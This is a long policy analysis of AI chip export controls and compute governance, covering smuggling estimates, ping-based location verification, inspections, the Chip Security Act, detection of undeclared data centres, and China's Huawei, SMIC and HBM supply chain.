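Press reports often value smuggled chips in dollars. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that valued the restricted Nvidia chips for sale illegally in China at $1 billion or more. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that Bloomberg uncovered, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, roughly $37,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips, and 450,000 chips would cost nearly $17 billion.

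Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $37,000 each, that is about 4,300 chips, or 1 per cent of the two-year estimate.

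Federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case in March 2026. They charged three people over servers that an American manufacturer had sold to a company in Southeast Asia, some of which allegedly went on to China. The servers sold to that company were worth $2.5 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* treats the full amount as the proceeds of smuggled chips, which may overstate how much reached China.

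A different approach is to look for the chips at their destination. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It describes routes that include purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia, and traces the owners behind one importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. This is good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching China in 2026. The report can't give a total, because it misses buyers who leave no public record.

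### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The best-known proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the idea in 2024, and CSET calls it ping-based location verification.

The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key answered this message. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

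Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 2 milliseconds. Even if the chip took no time to sign, the signal travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. This is consistent with its owner's claim that it is in a data centre across the Malaysian border. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a cautious checker would widen the radius to 300 kilometres, which would still exclude all of China.

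A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because someone cheating can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply is much harder to interpret. If the same chip answered after 40 milliseconds, it could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China, but a congested network or an indirect cable route could cause the same delay with the chip still in Malaysia. The scheme therefore needs servers fairly close to the data centres it checks.

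IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that this method is much harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough for an export officer to tell which country a chip is in, but not for a treaty inspector to tell which building it is in.

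In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. It isn't yet clear how well this would work on millions of chips or against a well-funded opponent.

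Even a genuine, accurate reply doesn't show who is using the chip. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) raised this objection soon after the Chip Security Act appeared. A Malaysian data centre that rents all its capacity to a Chinese developer would pass every test. Pings also reveal little while chips are being shipped or sitting in a warehouse, which is when resellers handle them.

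### What inspections and company statements add

An inspector who visits a data centre can read serial numbers, see whether the machines are running and ask who rents them. The inspector needn't check every chip. If a site has declared 10,000 chips and a tenth are missing, an inspector who looks for 30 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>).

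That calculation assumes that the owner can't prepare for the visit. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the group put out thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Counting boxes would not expose the dummies, but having a randomly chosen chip sign a message in front of the inspector probably would. An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day, and the owner could move them the next morning.

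On-site inspections take so much labour that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving them for high-risk exports. BIS has a small budget and old technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner could stage one or generate it with AI. Avellar suggests pinging chips routinely and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

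Under a third approach, the company itself attests that its chips are where they should be. This costs little and helps prosecutors pursue a company that knowingly lies, but it adds no independent evidence. A cloud provider's statement about its own data centre may be reliable, but a distributor can unknowingly pass on a reseller's lie.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already combines some of these methods. It uses signal delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

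It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a quarter. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and cites Nvidia as saying that the tool's signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would leave out the H100 and H200, the models in the Texas case. AI Frontiers suggests that a firmware update might be enough to add location verification to existing chips, but owners with something to hide are unlikely to install it.

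### What tracking would cost and catch

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five groups of methods. Three are inspections, done on site, by video, or by having the owner mail chips to an inspector. The fourth is inventory software, and the fifth is geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings, and inference from the networks a chip connects to.

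CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose any method that meets all four, which for now means inspections or pings.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to model what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings and a small number of inspections.

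With so many scenarios, the ranking probably doesn't depend on any single assumption about prices or smuggling rates. But all the scenarios use the same model, so the ranking could still be wrong if smugglers cheat in a way the model omits. If smugglers learned to extract keys cheaply, pings might detect very little, however much was spent on them. Feldgoise also expects tracking to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says nobody can know exactly how much.

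### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes at length. (Rehman says she has no legal training, but the quoted text supports her main points.)

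The committee's version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. The main options are site inspections, company statements and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of these options and leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. On that reading, a rule that accepted company statements alone might satisfy the Act, though it would be much weaker than CSET's proposal.

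| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce completes its assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |

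After the assessment, Commerce would have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until four years after the Act, though Commerce could move faster. The earlier version obliged Commerce to require the mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the March text only permits it to. A slow start would matter because the market is growing quickly. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will sell one and a half times as much in the year before the first deadline as in all previous years combined.

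Rehman's other main complaint is that the text calls for "periodic" on-site audits. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand, so she argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The quoted definition doesn't forbid surprise visits, though, and Commerce could require them when it writes the rule. She also objects that a central record of each exported chip's location and user would be optional. This may be the more serious defect for a verification regime, because without such a record, inspectors arriving a few years later would have to reconstruct where the chips went.

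The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

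Foster has a stake in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. It is still fair to call tracking untested against a government that wants to defeat it.

Some critics worry more about losing customers than about engineering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology with built-in controls, or might turn to other suppliers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also expects tracking to increase exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise refuse. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger may depend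 on how many untracked chips Huawei can offer. If every chipmaker belonged to the same verification regime, buyers could not switch to an untracked supplier.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December, includes the act. On 9 December the defence bill was before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

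### Tracking where inspectors cannot go

A duty on sellers can cover chips in countries that have not signed an agreement. If Nvidia makes answering pings a condition of sale, a data centre in a non-member state has to answer them, even if its government admits no officials. For new chips that stay online and whose buyers want to remain customers, this could provide a large part of universal coverage by keeping a reasonably current record of which country each chip is in, though not of what it is doing.

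The duty is weakest when a chip stops responding, because Nvidia would then know its serial number and last confirmed location but not whether it had broken, lost its connection or been taken to China. If a million tracked chips were abroad and 1 per cent of them stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, that would be 10,000 chips a month, more than twice as many as in the whole Texas case. Someone would have to visit the data centres to find out what had happened to them, and in a state that has accepted no inspectors, the seller can enter only with the owner's permission.

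The seller can still refuse to supply the owner again. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs next year's chips, but not to a front company set up for one large order, or to a government that already has enough chips for its purpose. Governments can also forbid their data centres to answer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any such back door. Foster plans a stricter bill under which a chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would give owners a stronger reason to answer, but it depends on stronger enforcement hardware in the chip.

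The tracking duty also applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China or any that Huawei designs. In the equation for outside compute, tracking reduces only the number of chips diverted next year.

How much that matters depends on the regime's limit. The CSET figure averages 225,000 chips a year. If each matches an H100, one buyer who collected them all would have the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under seven weeks. Tracking that stopped nine-tenths of the trade would stretch this to about 16 months, a useful but temporary delay. At a limit of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the same buyer would need 2.9 million chips, which would take about 13 years to smuggle at the present rate even without tracking, though newer chips would shorten that considerably.

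## Finding the chips that already exist

Nvidia can set conditions on chips it sells next year, but it has little control over those it sold in 2023, which their owners can keep running without asking anyone. A regime that tracked all new production perfectly would still have to find the chips already sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, try to work out how well inspectors could do this, and how small a data centre has to be before they start to miss it. Both authors are at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. They divide the enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks:

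- *Preventing escape from the control regime* means making sure that nobody breaks the rules in a data centre that inspectors already monitor.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition* means making sure that every new chip goes to such a data centre.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing chips that their owners have not declared.

Most old chips should enter the regime when their owners declare them at the start of the agreement, so the search only has to find the rest. If new chips are tracked successfully, the search has to succeed only once.

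The threshold will probably have to fall over time as algorithms improve, so Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to each task as the smallest forbidden cluster shrinks from a large data centre to the size of a rack.

Monitoring known data centres gets more expensive as more actors become able to break the rules, but it still works. Inspectors check each chip, and if they can't tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power. Tracking new chips also still works fairly well, since a few factories make them all and could halt production in the worst case. A low enough threshold might let someone build a secret factory for cruder chips, but that factory would still be easier to find than the small clusters that would break the rules at that threshold. The search for hidden chips has no fallback like cutting power or halting production. As clusters shrink, the buildings that house them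 look more ordinary, there are more buildings to check, and fewer people know about each cluster.

This ranking is plausible, but it partly rests on assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that strict regimes for known data centres and new chips would be technically sufficient, and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They may be too confident that new chips can be tracked, since the dies that TSMC made for Huawei came from the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

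### How many chips, and whose

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and they trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located about 15 per cent of the total in specific facilities.

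Two of these figures need adjusting. The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives cumulative sales of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 15 per cent is a share of an earlier, smaller total. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that when Epoch AI launched its catalogue in November 2025, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would make up 12 per cent of 20.2 million.

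Over about a year, Epoch AI, a private research group, has roughly tripled the share of global AI compute it can locate, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its catalogue covered 44 per cent of that compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. Its *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 per cent by 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

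A very large amount of computing power is still missing from the catalogue. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If that number tripled in 2026, as the total stock did in 2025, the missing 54 per cent would be about 26 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world was running a year earlier.

Very little of this is likely to be hidden. Epoch AI looks mainly for big sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, and says it misses many sites below 100 MW. The owners it doesn't list separately include cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects and national laboratories, according to its *FAQ*. A government could find most of these by asking. The chips already traced to the large American cloud companies would be even easier to find, provided the United States had joined.

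Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort. That is close to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though nothing suggests that one owner has them all. The guess is also smaller than the likely error in the data. An error of 5 per cent in the 20.2 million would change the total by about a million, and most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for chip sales extend from the central figure by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The ownership figures are even less certain because Epoch AI's main estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips.

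An inventory would also have to include chips not yet in use, which inspectors would miss even if they visited every working data centre in the world. Epoch AI allows for a delay of one or two quarters between sale and operation, which implies that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not running at the end of 2025.

### What satellites can see

The main visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat, and it normally needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant to remove it. Yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data showing that only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

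A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit a thousand sites, but at 0.1 MW they would have to pick out the AI clusters from tens of thousands of data centres and millions of ordinary businesses with similar loads.

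The evidence for drawing the line at 10 MW is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many were above 10 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, since a classifier that finds half of small sites on average would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. The detection rate doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake, which matters a lot when searching a whole country.

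Some sites above the threshold may also be hard to spot. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Conversely, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can.

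All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner were, inspectors could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They consider this part of their analysis very uncertain.

### When a thousand chips are enough

Whether a missed cluster matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At the sustained speed assumed earlier (40 per cent of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip), a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. They take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 79 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

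Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give a number for the threshold, and the strictest and loosest differ by that same factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest, at 10<sup>24</sup>. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, on the assumptions above.

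| Proposal | Training banned above | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, a cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite is mostly harmless by itself. Exceeding that limit takes something like 100,000 chips, and few actors could hide that many. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, a thousand chips are enough to exceed it, so a million missing chips could supply a thousand separate violators.

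The looser proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which is 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and Aguirre would ban those above 10<sup>20</sup>, or 100,000 H100s. Satellites can already find clusters of about these sizes if nobody hides them. Both proposals would also require licences for much smaller clusters, starting at 100 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre. Those rules would depend on owners reporting their clusters.

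Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit, forbidding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They choose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think setting them too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train by the estimate they use. A thousand H100s could do that much training in under four months, so their ban covers training that many owners of old chips could do.

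A high threshold gives less protection if an owner can train one model across several linked sites. Ten clusters of 5,000 H100s, each drawing about 5 MW, would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 19 months if linking them did not slow training, though in practice it would. Because of this possibility, Scher and Thiergart recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a regime track chips rather than data centres. They point out that many existing buildings have enough power for a cluster of that size. Factories can register new chips, but tracking old ones means reconstructing years of sales records.

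### Informants and worn-out chips

These difficulties matter less if satellite images only supplement other methods, as Baker and colleagues propose. Three of their six main layers of verification rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies), and each could reveal an undeclared data centre. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, supply-chain records and short-notice inspections. Governments could start on most of these measures without waiting for new technology.

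Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear, since whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 98 per cent with 200 such people and 18 per cent with ten. These numbers are invented, and a government that picked its staff for loyalty would face a lower risk of exposure in both cases. But the example suggests that informants, like satellites, are most useful against large sites. Intelligence agencies may have other sources but be unwilling to reveal them to another government.

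Another answer is that old chips wear out, so an incomplete search matters less each year. There is little good evidence on how quickly this happens. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figures are disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, but it doesn't model retirements. Commercial lifetimes could also understate how long chips can last, because a cloud company may scrap a working chip when a newer one does the job with less electricity. An owner who can't buy the newer chip has no reason to scrap the old one.

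If a tenth of a million hidden chips fail each year, 590,000 are left after five years and 100,000 after 22. Doubling the failure rate cuts the 22 years to ten. That decline might be tolerable under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which 100,000 chips would still need most of a year to reach. It would help little under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, because even at the higher failure rate the stock would take 31 years to fall to a thousand chips.

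Better algorithms also offset the loss of chips as they age. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a stock that lost a tenth of its chips in a year could still do 1.8 times as much as the year before. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a fixed amount of compute, or a fixed capability, out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences. On that view, an imperfect search could still be worthwhile, because it only has to work until the defences are ready.

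### Known chips in a state that stays out

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that once inspectors find a hidden facility, someone brings it under monitoring or dismantles it, but they don't discuss who would do this or how. A non-member's data centres may not be secret, so the main difficulty is monitoring or dismantling them.

In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips. Horinger's estimated capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 100,000 for Horinger. At their rated speed, Huawei's chips could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP there in under ten months, though they may be slower in practice. Anyone can find Horinger on a satellite image,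 but inspectors could not enter it if China stayed out of an agreement.

Chip suppliers could agree to sell such a state new chips only after it declares its old ones and admits inspectors. As with tracking, this gives suppliers little leverage over an owner who already has enough chips for a forbidden training run. The number of such owners depends on the threshold. At 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a forbidden run takes a site like Horinger, whose owner probably wants to keep expanding and would need more chips. At 10<sup>24</sup>, it takes a thousand chips, and an owner with that many could break the rule within a month without buying any more.

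## China's separate chip supply chain

The Ascend chips at Horinger come from a supply chain that China is building for itself. Huawei designs them, SMIC makes a growing share of the processors, and Chinese memory makers have begun to produce HBM. No other state has its own version of every layer of the chain, so China would be the hardest state for chip suppliers to constrain if it stayed out of an agreement. In late 2026 China makes roughly 3 per cent of the world's new AI compute, mainly because it is short of memory.

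### Huawei's designs

Huawei's current processor, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI puts its peak speed on 8-bit numbers at 1,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version above the H100. The two sources may be using different number formats, since the Ascend 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Developers can run a finished model on 4-bit numbers, but they mostly train with longer ones.

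The two versions of the chip differ in their memory. The 950PR has plentiful but slow memory, which suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the prompt. The 950DT's memory moves data two and a half times as fast, which matters more when the model generates its reply.

Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. It now expects the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Ascend 970 follows in 2028, and Huawei says each of these generations will double the computing power of the last. Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch AI calculates that its best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and will be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. The 970 would be Huawei's first chip to come close to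 Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

Better manufacturing will contribute little to that doubling. SMIC's next process should fit only 20 per cent more transistors into each square millimetre, so Huawei will have to put larger dies, or more of them, into each package, which makes every packaging failure more expensive. From 2030 Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding and is trying first on phone processors.

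Huawei also compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 linked processors at the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's fastest network joins 72. These figures overstate Huawei's advantage, because data crossing its larger system passes through shared links that can become congested. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier Huawei system of 384 chips drew nearly four times the power of a comparable Nvidia system. A government that cares more about total compute than electricity costs might accept the higher power use.

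Software is a further handicap. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips to run the trained models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Counting Ascend chips in H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates how much training they can do.

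### SMIC and the missing EUV machines

According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process. Its best version in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 showed real progress in density but a large remaining gap in energy efficiency.

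The main obstacle is lithography. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its circuits with deep ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength. To print lines too fine for a single exposure, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process with this method before the end of the decade.

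A Chinese EUV machine would remove that limit, but Epoch AI thinks one is unlikely until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Meanwhile, SMIC depends on deep ultraviolet machines it bought from ASML, so China's supply chain is not wholly separate.

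SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the proportion of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the older Ascend 910C would work, and 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because doing so would give it twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

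The same assumption gives a rough idea of how much of SMIC's capacity Huawei needs. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which 50 would work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies. That takes 43,000 wafers, or about 3,600 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's order would fit easily within that capacity even if SMIC's yield were a third of the assumed one.

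Other Chinese firms may have more trouble. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Huawei's phone processors also need this capacity. But Liang and Li compare capacity only with design, and memory is a stronger candidate than design for the main bottleneck.

### Memory, the present limit

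*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Reuters report whose sources say Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise their output. In late October, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation.

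Huawei says it designed the Ascend 950's memory itself, but it has given few details about production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, notes that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming a source, although no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume. The memory could come from CXMT or its smaller rival XMC, perhaps with some foreign memory as well. Huawei is certainly doing serious research on HBM. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* describes a paper that Huawei will present in February 2027 on a custom HBM made by bonding five wafers together, though a conference paper doesn't show who could manufacture such a stack by the million.

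Epoch AI infers Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory Huawei could have obtained from each source. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's estimates using the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
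| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

On these figures, chips with Chinese HBM supply only a seventh of Huawei's new compute, while chips with foreign HBM supply more than two-fifths. The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high, because CXMT expected to start making HBM3E late in the year, though it could have delivered an older type before then. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimate is highly speculative, as Epoch AI says, because it relies on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

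Prices also point to a shortage of memory. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed tight component supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips, half of all those in the table, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Memory will probably not remain the main limit for long. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in the compute it gets from each gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. By then, Huawei's slow processors, largely a result of SMIC's old machines, will limit its output almost as much as memory does.

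### China's share of world output

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's 880,000 is less than 4 per cent of that. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at 80 per cent, which makes the Chinese total about 1.1 million. If Nvidia has kept the 65.5 per cent share it had among large designers at the end of 2025, the world total is about 35 million, and China makes about 3 per cent of it.

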